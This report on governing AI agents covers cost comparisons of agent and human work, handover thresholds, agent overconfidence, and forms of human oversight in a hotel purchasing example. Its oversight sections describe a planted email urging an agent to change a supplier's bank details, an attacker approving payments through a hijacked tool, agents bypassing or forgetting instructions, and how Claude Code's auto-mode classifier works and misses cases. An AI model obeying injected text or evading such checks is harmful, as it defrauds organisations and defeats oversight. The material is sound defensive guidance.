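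The 3/*n* rule applies here too, so an agent that never oversteps in 50 trials could still overstep about 6% of the time. Because an agent may find one trick and use it repeatedly, 50 variations on the same over-limit refund are weaker evidence than 50 different situations in which it could overstep.

### When the model changes

A test result applies only to the model, instructions and tools that the organisation tested, so an update can make it obsolete. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, drew on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers and found that AI capabilities mostly improve broadly and continuously, with little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow sets of tasks. But a new model that is better on average may not be better at a particular step.

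OpenAI's comparison tables include two versions of a rival's model. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%, up from 17.4% for Fable 5. On the coding test DeepSWE, it scored 67.4%, down from 69.9%. The drop is small and may be due to chance, but a company using the agent for similar coding work could not assume that the update had helped.

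The organisation should record the exact model version with each result, ask the supplier for notice of changes, and keep enough unused cases to test the next version. If the supplier can replace the model without notice, the shop's 300 error-free cases may come from a version that no longer handles its refunds.

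## Comparing the cost of agent, person and reviewed agent

Once an organisation has measured how often its staff and an agent get a step wrong, it can compare the expected cost of three arrangements: the agent works alone, a person works alone, or a person reviews the agent's work. Expected cost is the long-run average cost per case, including losses from mistakes.

Suppose a company has to decide who should explain the unmatched payments in its monthly accounts. A bookkeeper who costs £20 an hour takes 24 minutes to explain one, or six minutes to check an explanation from the agent. If a wrong explanation gets through, the company loses the payment, for example because it never reclaims a sum that it paid twice. These figures are invented:

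| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | What the agent costs per case | £0.50 |
| *h* | What a person costs per case | £8 |
| *r* | What it costs a person to review the agent's result | £2 |
| *eA* | Share of cases the agent gets wrong | 4% |
| *eH* | Share of cases the person gets wrong | 2% |
| *c* | Catch rate, the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer detects and stops | 60% or 13.6% |
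| *L* | Average loss from an error that nobody stops | Varies |

The expected costs are:

agent alone = *a* + *eA* × *L*

person alone = *h* + *eH* × *L*

reviewed agent = *a* + *r* + *eA* × [(1 − *c*) × *L* + *c* × *h*]

With review, the company pays for both the agent and the reviewer on every case. When the agent is wrong, the reviewer either misses the error, which costs the company *L*, or catches it, and a person redoes the work at a cost of *h*.

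| Loss per error | Agent alone | Person alone | Reviewed agent, 60% caught | Reviewed agent, 13.6% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £2.50 | £9.00 | £3.49 | £4.27 |
| £200 | £8.50 | £12.00 | £5.89 | £9.46 |
| £375 | £15.50 | £15.50 | £8.69 | £15.50 |
| £1,000 | £40.50 | £28.00 | £18.69 | £37.10 |

If the bookkeeper catches 60% of the agent's errors, having her review its work costs less than using the agent alone once the loss per error exceeds about £91, and less than having her do the work herself whatever the loss per error. Review also leaves fewer errors than she would make by herself, because it cuts the agent's error rate from 4% to 1.6%.

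At a catch rate of 13.6%, however, review is never the cheapest option. That rate comes from research on coding prompts and may not apply to bookkeeping. The agent alone costs least below about £375, and the bookkeeper alone costs least above that. Tomašev and colleagues similarly note that rigorous monitoring of high-consequence tasks can add so much to the cost of using an agent that a person becomes cheaper.

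A reviewed agent costs less than an agent alone when *L* is greater than *h* + *r* / (*eA* × *c*). The company can look up its wage costs and test for the error rates, but few organisations know their catch rate. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), an analysis of AI in regulated firms, every pilot project reports accuracy, but almost none report whether the tool can detect its own errors or whether anyone can trace its citations. Both affect how much work a reviewer has to do.

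The catch rate is the share of errors that are both noticed and corrected. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates errors in US food assistance payments. In its main case, AI flags 80% of the detectable errors and staff correct 80% of those, so only 64% of detectable errors are fixed. Failed corrections also take staff time, which the formula above does not include.

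Spending less on review may also lower the catch rate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence from patent offices, where some promotions reduce the hours an examiner has for each application. Examiners then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

### What the formulas leave out

Reviewers sometimes reject good work. If the bookkeeper wrongly rejects 5% of the agent's correct explanations and redoes them, the average cost per case rises by about 38p. If she catches 60% of the agent's errors, review is then cheaper than using the agent alone only when an uncaught error costs more than £107, instead of £91.

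The formula also assumes that whoever redoes a case gets it right. If the bookkeeper gets 2% of the redone cases wrong, this adds only 48p to the average cost per case, even when an error costs £1,000. But the agent's mistakes are probably concentrated in difficult cases, and if she gets a quarter of the redone cases wrong, the added cost is £6.

Passing work to a fallible reviewer can be worse than no review. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated review for an environmental AI system that was 92.7% accurate by itself. Sending its doubtful cases to a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy to 91.3%, while a reviewer who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. When the cost of a missed case was low, review cost slightly more than the errors it prevented.

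The comparison needs separate entries for delay and the cost of setting up the agent. If a company spends £4,800 on setup and has 40 unmatched payments a month, setup adds £5 per case when spread over two years. The agent alone then costs less than the bookkeeper only if an error costs less than £125. For a company with thousands of cases a month, the same expense would add very little to each case.

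The comparison should also include a stronger agent working alone, which may cost less than reviewing a weak one. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet alone with Claude Haiku, a cheaper and weaker model, followed by an AI review. Neither arrangement let an error through in 20 packets of work, but Haiku with review cost 2.2 times as much as Sonnet alone and took 3.2 times as long. Twenty packets are too few to show that the two are equally reliable.

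### When the agent should hand over a single case

The company doesn't have to treat every case in the same way. Suppose the agent has proposed an explanation and puts the probability that it is right at *p*. If the company accepts the explanation, its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. If the agent hands the case to the bookkeeper, the company pays *h* for her work and still risks her mistakes, at an expected cost of *eH* × *L*. It has already paid for the agent's attempt, so *a* makes no difference. The agent should therefore act if

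(1 − *p*) × *L* < *h* + *eH* × *L*

or, after dividing both sides by *L*,

1 − *p* < *h* / *L* + *eH*

For a £500 payment, the right-hand side is 1.6% + 2% = 3.6%, so the agent should act only if it is more than 96.4% confident. For a £100 payment, the threshold is 90%. The threshold never rises above 98%, however large the payment, because the bookkeeper is right only 98% of the time.

Reviewing the agent's answer costs less than redoing the case, so the company can add review as a middle option. For a £500 payment, if the bookkeeper catches 60% of the agent's errors, the cheapest policy is to let the agent act alone above 99.3% confidence, have her review its answer between 92.2% and 99.3%, and give her the whole case below 92.2%. If she catches 13.6% of the errors, review is worth paying for only between about 96.3% and 97.0%.

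These thresholds use the bookkeeper's error rate on all cases, but she will receive the ones the agent finds hard. If she gets 10% of those wrong, the agent should act on a £500 payment whenever it is more than 88.4% confident, because handing the case over prevents fewer errors. The company should therefore measure her error rate on the kinds of cases it expects to hand over. It should also raise *h* when she is busy, because each extra case then delays her other work.

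### From the reject option to learning to defer

Researchers have studied this choice since the 1950s. Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings by machines that recognise printed characters. In 1970 he published a general account of the trade-off between errors and rejections. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes later research on models that may decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong.

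In the notation used here, the simplest version of Chow's rule is to hand over a case when 1 − *p* is greater than *h* / *L*. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out that this rule treats the second decision-maker as perfect, which is why it leaves out *eH*. For the £500 payment, leaving out *eH* raises the threshold from 96.4% to 98.4%, so the bookkeeper receives cases on which her work costs more than it saves.

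Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, corrected this with an approach they called learning to defer, in which the decision to hand over depends on the person's accuracy as well as the model's confidence. For example, a skin cancer model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment would normally pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient may be better off with the model's uncertain answer. They also proved that the older approach is a special case of theirs, in which the person's expected loss is the same for every decision.

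Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a way to train two functions together, one that predicts the answer and one that decides whether the model or the expert should give it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a junior AI agent that can consult a more reliable senior one. After finishing its work, the junior should ask for help if its confidence is below *q* − *γ* / *L*, where *q* is the senior's chance of being right, *γ* is the cost of asking and *L* is the cost of a wrong answer. With *q* at 98%, *γ* at £8 and *L* at £500, the threshold is again 96.4%.

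### How far to trust an agent's confidence

The rule works only if the agent's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated agent is right in about 97% of the cases where it reports 97% confidence. If an agent is right in only 85% of those cases, the company can expect to lose an average of £75 on each £500 payment, when handing the case to the bookkeeper would have cost £18. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) proved in *Act or Escalate?* that, for a similar rule, expected cost rises as an agent's systematic over- or underconfidence grows.

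Recent tests suggest that uncorrected confidence is a poor basis for the decision. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents attempt 100 difficult coding tasks, then asked a second agent running on the same model to inspect each result and estimate the chance that it was correct:

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
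| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

These models are about a year old and the tasks were hard for them, so newer agents on easier work may be better calibrated. But the estimates also barely distinguished successful attempts from failed ones. Given one of each, the agents gave the successful attempt the higher estimate only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

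Recalibration, which adjusts stated confidence to match past results, fixes only part of this. It almost eliminated GPT-5.2-Codex's average calibration error, but it can't separate good work from bad if the original estimates were similar for both. An agent that succeeds about 35% of the time might then report about 35% confidence in every case and hand them all over. As the second agent, Gemini and Claude were somewhat better at telling good work from bad when asked to look for bugs before estimating, though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

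An average can also hide large errors in both directions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred eight models' confidence from how often they handed over decisions such as loan approvals and content moderation. GPT-5-mini's inferred confidence averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on some groups of loan applications and overestimated it by as much as 27 on some groups of online comments. Across all eight models, 66% of the combinations of model and group showed overconfidence.

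Stating the costs in the agent's instructions may not be enough either. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as handing over the case, and gave them an estimate of a prediction's accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, made the right choice in 62% of cases without the cost information and 64% with it. When it could also reason at length before answering, this rose to 79%. After being trained to calculate the expected cost, the model chose correctly in nearly 100% of cases, but in only about 84% when the researchers removed the accuracy estimate and it had to produce its own.

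Training can improve an agent's estimates of its own success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent for matching its confidence to the outcome of tasks in a simulated household. Its average calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its success rate did not fall. The agent learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, but still had difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An organisation's choice of tools also matters, since *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, systematically made agents overconfident.

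A safer method is to treat the agent's confidence as a score and choose the cut-off from observed results. The company sorts past cases by score, works out what each cut-off would have cost, picks the cheapest and checks it on new cases. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does something similar for content moderation, using a separate model to estimate whether each answer is right. The company may need different cut-offs for different kinds of case, such as bank fees and suspected duplicate payments. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) recommended separate cut-offs after showing that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors.

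By the 3/*n* rule, the company needs about 83 accepted cases without an error to support a 96.4% threshold. It should also check the cases just above the cut-off separately, because many easy cases could hide a high error rate there.

### Do people and AI do better together?

The formula for a reviewed agent assumes that adding a person reduces errors. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tests a broader version of this assumption in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. They yielded 370 effect sizes, measured as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average results divided by their typical spread.

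The human-AI combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On tasks that involved choosing among set options, the combinations did worse than the better of the two (−0.27). On tasks that involved creating something open-ended, such as text or an image, they did better (0.19), but with only 34 effect sizes this gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

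When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both (0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (−0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, and people with the AI's advice 69%. The AI also scored 73% at identifying birds, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

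Those experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI, so they are now largely of historical interest. In October 2026 the same researchers published a much larger analysis, limited to generative AI, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier study, and finds a similar pattern. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Its confidence interval overlaps with the earlier study's, so it doesn't show that combinations have become worse.

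AI agents found the papers and extracted the data for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so it may contain unnoticed errors. It found that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this is a correlation and the experiments also differed in other ways. The 2024 study found only three experiments with such a division planned in advance.

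So having the bookkeeper check all the agent's explanations may be worse than splitting the cases between her and the agent. TechTarget's *Humans and AI* reports that Vaccaro sees promise in letting a well-calibrated system handle the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to a person. If the law requires a person to decide, people using AI should be compared with people alone, and both analyses favour using AI in that comparison. Neither analysis compares costs, so a combination slightly less accurate than the best performer could still be the cheapest choice.

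### Losses that an average should not decide

Expected cost is a reasonable guide when a company handles many cases and can absorb each loss, but a poor one when a single mistake could ruin the company. A £2 million loss would put a firm with £1 million in the bank out of business before it could recover the money over future cases.

The company also can't measure the probability of a £2 million error well enough to calculate the expected loss. By the 3/*n* rule, even 3,000 cases without such an error are consistent with a rate as high as about 0.1%, so the expected loss per case could be from almost nothing to £2,000. The agent saves £7.50 a case compared with the bookkeeper, which is irrelevant against that range.

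Losses to people outside the organisation may not appear in its accounts. If a shop's agent wrongly refuses a customer an £80 refund, adding the £80 to *L* corrects the total cost, but the shop still keeps the savings from using the agent while the customer bears the risk of such errors.

The usual answer is to set a fixed limit and apply it before comparing costs. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes such limits for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The software must meet a separate limit for each critical kind of error, such as a wrong amount or a missing minus sign, and a good average can't make up for missing one. Lonkar compares each limit with the upper bound on the error rate, and wants organisations to set the limits before they see the test results. The proposal is theoretical and not backed by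 a trial.

In the accounts example, the company might rule out any arrangement where one mistake could cost more than £5,000 or the upper bound on serious errors exceeds 1%. It would then choose the cheapest remaining arrangement. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a related approach, in which a model handles as many cases as it can while staying below a maximum error rate.

Fixed limits have their own drawbacks. A £5,000 limit treats payments of £4,999 and £5,001 differently for no good reason, and whoever chooses it is still implicitly putting a monetary value on harm. Keeping a step with people may also hurt outsiders if the agent would have made fewer serious mistakes. But a manager who wants to use the agent can easily justify it by assuming a very small probability of disaster, and a limit set in advance prevents that. The company should apply the same limit to the bookkeeper's work.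 If neither she nor the agent meets it, reassigning the step won't help, so the company has to reduce the possible loss, for example by having its bank hold large payments for three days.

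## Choosing the form of human oversight

The cost comparison assumed that a person checks each result after the agent produces it. A person can also step in before the agent starts, before it takes a particular action, while it works, or weeks afterwards. These forms of oversight take different amounts of staff time and miss different mistakes, so most organisations will need several of them for the same agent.

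Suppose a hotel group uses an agent to buy towels, food and cleaning supplies. The agent checks stock, compares suppliers' prices, and drafts and sends about 1,000 orders a month. An extra zero on a quantity could cost thousands of pounds, but nobody wants to approve every small order.

### Approving a plan before work starts

Before acting on a request, the agent writes a plan, which a manager approves, changes or sends back. If she asks for new bedding for 40 rooms, the agent might propose to get three quotes, order from the cheapest supplier and sell the old bedding. She never wanted the sale, so she can remove it from the plan before it happens.

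The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, suggests that letting a person edit an agent's plan may be more productive than asking for a yes or no. A person who approves the plan can still choose how closely to watch the work. *Choose a permission mode*, from the instructions for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code (April 2026 copy), lists options that include approving a plan and letting the agent proceed automatically, or approving it and reviewing each edit by hand.

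Plan approval suits long jobs and vague requests, where a misunderstanding at the start could waste hours of work. It takes little of the manager's time, because one decision covers many actions. But the manager approves the plan before the agent has checked prices and stock, so the agent may later have good reason to depart from it, for example if the cheapest supplier has no double duvets.

The plan should therefore include terms that software can check, such as the budget, the permitted suppliers and the quantities. If an order falls outside these terms, the software returns it to the manager. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber security agencies from five countries, similarly recommends comparing an agent's current objectives with an approved version before the agent acts.

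### Approving single actions

When an order needs prior approval, the agent prepares it and the software holds it until a person approves or rejects it. The software does this whether or not the agent asks for approval. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) places approval checkpoints in the "harness", the software that surrounds a model and turns its output into actions.

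This pattern suits actions that are rare and either costly or hard to undo. At three minutes an order, approving all 1,000 would take 50 hours a month. An order drafted in the evening would also wait until morning. If only 60 orders a month exceed £2,000, approving just those would take three hours.

The approver needs to know what she is agreeing to. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and a written justification for high-risk decisions. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, explains complicated commands in plain language and mentions their side effects. For a purchase, the software should also copy the supplier's quote directly into the request, because if the agent has misread the quote, its summary may repeat the mistake.

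The company also has to decide how long an approval lasts. In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files ends with the session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. If a later command resembles a permitted one but looks riskier, CodeBuddy can prompt for approval again. At the hotel group, an approval should cover one order from one supplier for one amount, and lapse if the agent changes any of these.

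Human approval most often fails because people approve from habit, especially when nearly every request is harmless. It can also fail because nobody is there to answer. IMDA recommends refusing the action by default in that case. This is safe for a £20,000 furniture order but could leave a hotel without milk, so the company should name a deputy for urgent orders.

### Delayed execution with a right to cancel

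Here the agent schedules an action, and the software notifies a person, who has a set time to cancel it before it goes ahead. If the action is an order, for example, she can cancel it before the supplier sees it, which a refund or a later correction can't do.

Letting a person cancel an agent's planned actions before they take effect suits frequent actions that are usually right and can wait, such as orders for towels. A manager might spend ten minutes each afternoon looking through the next day's orders and cancelling two, instead of answering 40 separate requests. This doesn't suit urgent actions, such as calling a plumber about a burst pipe.

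The weakness is that silence counts as consent, even if the manager is on holiday. If the agent schedules an order at 5 p.m. on Friday with a 24-hour delay, the software will send it on Saturday, when the purchasing office is closed. The delay should count only the hours when somebody is on duty to check the list.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends quarantining requests to delete logs until a person approves them. This is stricter than a right to cancel, under which the logs would be deleted if nobody reviewed the request. An organisation should use a right to cancel only if it could tolerate the action going ahead without review.

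### Escalation by rule or by doubt

Escalating a case means handing it to a person. Software can do this by rule whenever an order meets a fixed condition, such as a new supplier or a price 20% above the last one. The agent may also escalate a case when it is unsure, for example because two hotels have given conflicting delivery instructions.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that designers or operators decide when an action needs approval, and that agents also stop and escalate when a situation is uncertain. Rules set in advance can send a case to a person even when the agent is confident but wrong, and escalation can cover unusual cases that nobody wrote a rule for. An organisation can use both if the agent can add cases it is unsure about to the list a person reviews, but cannot remove any.

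Escalation takes little staff time when exceptions are rare. It works badly if the rules are too tight or out of date. A rule that flags any price increase above 5% will send the purchasing office too many orders to review when food prices rise, and staff will start approving them without checking.

IMDA describes an agent that handles internal IT requests at Dayos, an automation company. Dayos graded each type of request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could feasibly review it. The agent resolves 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It takes no action on the remaining 10%, which include security changes. An agent may also influence which rule applies to it.

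But the agent also judges each request's urgency and complexity. If it mistakes a security change for a routine request, the change could go through without the engineer's check. Escalation rules are safer when they are based on facts the agent can't alter, such as which system an action would change.

### Live monitoring with power to stop

In live monitoring, a person or a program follows the agent's actions as they happen and can stop them. IMDA suggests alerts for events such as unauthorised access attempts or too many uses of a tool in a short time. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones may require halting the agent until somebody has assessed the problem.

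This pattern suits long or fast-moving work in which a problem shows up in the sequence of actions rather than in any single one. One order for 50 pillows is ordinary, but ten identical orders from the same hotel in an hour probably mean that the agent is stuck in a loop.

Somebody has to be available whenever the agent runs, and even then they will react more slowly than software. If the agent sends an order every ten seconds and the person on duty takes five minutes to notice and react, 30 orders will go out first. Reid and colleagues note that oversight of systems with several agents can become saturated faster than people can intervene. An automatic pause, after which a person decides whether the agent may resume, is therefore usually better than an alert alone.

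Staff must be able to stop the agent without its cooperation, for example by cancelling its login. They also need to know what it left unfinished. If the agent sent an order but was stopped before recording it, the person who takes over may well order the same goods again.

### Later review and the arithmetic of sampling

With later review, the agent acts freely and people check the results afterwards. The company can check every order or only a sample. Checking everything suits small volumes, or cases where mistakes are expensive but can still be corrected for a while. Checking a sample takes less work, but most of the wrong orders will never reach a reviewer.

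Either way, the review has to happen before a mistake causes harm. Dayos audits a selection of its automated requests biweekly because it considers all of those actions reversible, but some may not be. If the agent grants a password reset to an impostor, staff can cancel the reset, but the impostor may already have read confidential files.

Suppose 20 of the hotel group's 1,000 orders are wrong, and software selects each order for checking with a probability of 5%. The chance that a wrong order escapes the sample is 95%, and the chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The chance that at least one of them reaches the reviewer is therefore

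1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

This assumes that she recognises every mistake she sees. If she catches 60% of them, she has a 3% chance of finding each wrong order, and her chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − 0.97²⁰ = 46%.

Even with a perfect reviewer, a 5% sample contains on average one of the 20 wrong orders, and the other 19 go uncorrected. Random sampling can show that an agent has a problem, but it gives little protection to any individual case. To have a 95% chance of sampling at least one wrong order, the company would have to check about 14% of all orders, or 140 a month.

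It can do better by choosing which orders to check. Suppose 100 orders involve a new supplier, an unusual price or a large quantity, and 12 of the 20 mistakes are among them. The company still checks about 50 orders, but concentrates on this group:

| | Orders | Wrong orders | Checked at random | Checked by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier, unusual price or large quantity | 100 | 12 | 5 | 32 |
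| All other orders | 900 | 8 | 45 | 18 |
| Average number of wrong orders sampled | | | 1 | 4 |
| Chance of sampling at least one | | | 64% | 99% |

If a reviewer catches 60% of mistakes, sampling by risk gives a 93% chance of finding at least one, compared with 46% for random sampling.

The gain depends on knowing where the mistakes are. If all 20 mistakes were in the group that the company considered safe, checking 2% of that group would have only a 33% chance of including any of them. The company should always keep some random checks in that group, and software should pick the orders so that neither the agent nor the staff can predict which ones will be checked.

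Sampling by risk also distorts the apparent error rate. Finding four wrong orders among 50 checked would make the overall error rate look like 8%, when it is actually 2%. To estimate the overall rate, the company has to calculate each group's rate and weight it by the number of orders in the group.

### Hard limits in the connected system

All the patterns so far rely on somebody noticing a mistake. A hard limit works differently, because it makes certain actions impossible whether or not anyone is watching. The hotel group might set these limits in its purchasing system:

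| Type of limit | What the purchasing system enforces | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | No order above £2,000 without a person's approval | An extra nought on a quantity |
| Rate | No more than 60 orders or £15,000 a day | A repeated order, or a large order split into small ones |
| Recipients | Orders only to suppliers approved by the finance staff | A fake supplier |
| Data | The agent can read stock and prices, but cannot read or change bank details | A false request to redirect payments |

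The company could instead write "never change a supplier's bank details" in the agent's instructions. The agent may misread that sentence or lose track of it during a long job. It may also receive an email, apparently from a supplier, that calls a change of bank details a "correction to the remittance record" and says the finance director has agreed. Whether the agent obeys its instructions then depends on how it interprets two conflicting texts.

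If the purchasing system gives the agent's login no permission to edit bank details, the agent can still draft an order, but any attempt to change the account fails, however the agent interprets its instructions. IMDA recommends enforcing such limits in the system wherever possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" its instructions, and users may word them differently.

The limit belongs in the purchasing system because a check in the harness covers only actions that pass through the harness. A second agent or an old script that uses the same login would bypass that check. The company also has to close other routes. An agent that operates a web browser under a staff member's login can do whatever that person can, including editing the bank details.

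The Australian Signals Directorate gives an invented example of a purchasing agent without such limits. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity.

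IMDA's framework describes a more careful arrangement at Terminal 3, a data privacy company whose agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent can use and the maximum total it can pay. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those limits. The agent receives only reference codes in place of salaries and bank account numbers, so it can't leak them.

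Hard limits take little effort once they are in place, and they can replace some approvals. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, lets its developers run coding agents in sandboxes, closed environments where an agent can run some commands without asking for approval. It does this partly to reduce the burden on the people who approve commands.

But a foolish order can still fall within the limits. The agent could order £1,900 of the wrong towels from an approved supplier every day. With a limit of £15,000 a day and a weekly review, it could spend £105,000 badly before anyone looked. If the company could bear only £30,000 of bad spending, it would have to review the orders every two days or lower the limit. If limits are too tight, staff who keep running into them may lend the agent their own logins.

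The agent must not be able to raise its own limits, and the company should test those limits by having the agent attempt forbidden actions. If the agent only replies that it isn't allowed to change bank details, the test hasn't shown that the purchasing system would have blocked the change.

### Automated reviewers in 2026

Some actions are too varied for fixed limits and too numerous for people to approve. An automated reviewer can handle these by allowing, blocking or referring each action before it runs. Auto mode for Claude Code is a prominent example. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August, and in October the company announced that it would extend the mode to most of its Claude apps.

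Many actions pass without review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent may read and search files and do anything the user has specifically permitted in the settings, although auto mode suspends permissions broad enough to let it run any code. The agent may also edit files within its project folder, because people can examine those changes in the version history.

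Other actions, including operating system commands, requests to websites and changes outside the project folder, go to a classifier. This is a separate model that judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons through the case at length before deciding, so the company pays for careful reasoning only for flagged actions.

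The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, running untrusted code, and bypassing review on shared systems. It also interprets requests narrowly, so asking the agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of the code) doesn't authorise it to delete them from the server that colleagues use.

The classifier judges authorisation by reading the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain malicious instructions. It therefore can't always check the agent's facts. A similar reviewer for the hotel group would see an order for 500 towels at £6 each, but not the quote, so ordinary software would have to compare the prices.

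Users and administrators can set firmer rules that block an action or always require the user's approval. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* says that these rules apply before the classifier sees the action. The classifier should never approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The session limit is needed because an agent that alternated between blocked and harmless actions would never reach three in a row. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the session instead.

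In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A purchasing reviewer could make the same mistake if it treated "sort out the towel shortage" as permission to sign a two-year contract.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business depends on. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, describes customers who do this. An engineer at the software company Gusto leaves auto mode and checks each action when he works on such systems. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Engineers at the vehicle technology company Nuro ban the most dangerous commands in their settings. These are selected success stories, but they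 show how companies combine an automated reviewer with hard limits and human approval.

### Where official guidance puts the checkpoints

Singapore launched its governance framework for AI agents in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA published a revised version in May. The framework recommends requiring human approval at significant points, since people can't continuously oversee everything an agent does at scale.

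Its examples include high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision, and irreversible ones, such as deleting data, sending messages or making payments. Another example is unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may also set their own checkpoints, for example on purchases above a certain sum.

IMDA offers the list as a set of examples, and its own case studies are more flexible than a literal reading, which would require a person to approve every email and payment. At Terminal 3, for example, a person sets the total for the month's payroll in advance and the agent makes the payments within it.

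Joint guidance from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, announced on 1 May by the US cyber security agency CISA (2026), is more restrictive. It recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Even a low-risk task can lead to a high-impact action, such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records, so an agent should have approval before taking one.

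One suggestion is to require several agents to agree when the stakes are moderate, and a person's approval as well when they are high. Because models often make the same mistakes, an organisation that follows this advice should count the agents together as a single check.

The two documents also differ on who may choose the checkpoints. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners leave this to designers or operators, whereas IMDA lets users add checkpoints to the organisation's own. Tencent's CodeBuddy goes further by letting users relax the defaults on lower-risk projects. A reasonable compromise is to let staff add checks freely but require the accountable owner's consent to remove one. GitLab's *Working with agents* warns that reviews tend to erode under time pressure if the workflow doesn't require them, and advises keeping checks light for low-risk work.

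Checkpoints can also be useful in the middle of a job. IMDA describes an agent at Bank of Singapore that reads customers' financial documents and drafts a memo explaining where their wealth came from. Staff review the agent's work after it has assessed the documents and again at the end. An incorrect salary figure is easier to spot beside the payslip than in a finished memo, where several conclusions may already depend on it.

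### Matching the patterns to the grades

The grades for stakes, reversibility and ambiguity give a starting point for choosing among these patterns. Hard limits apply in every row of the table.

| Stakes | Reversible? | Ambiguity | Suggested oversight | Example at the hotel group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Low | The agent acts; staff review a small sample | Reordering soap that the supplier will take back |
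| Low | Yes | High | The agent acts; staff review a larger sample, weighted towards doubtful cases | Choosing a substitute for a sold-out towel |
| Low | No | Low | Software checks the action before it runs; staff review a sample to find recurring faults | Ordering a day's milk |
| Low | No | High | The agent escalates by rule or when in doubt | Answering a supplier's complaint about a late reply |
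| High | Yes | Low | Delayed execution, or review of every case before the undo window closes | A £20,000 furniture order with 48 hours to cancel |
| High | Yes | High | A person approves the plan and then reviews the result | Moving all linen orders to a new supplier for a trial month |
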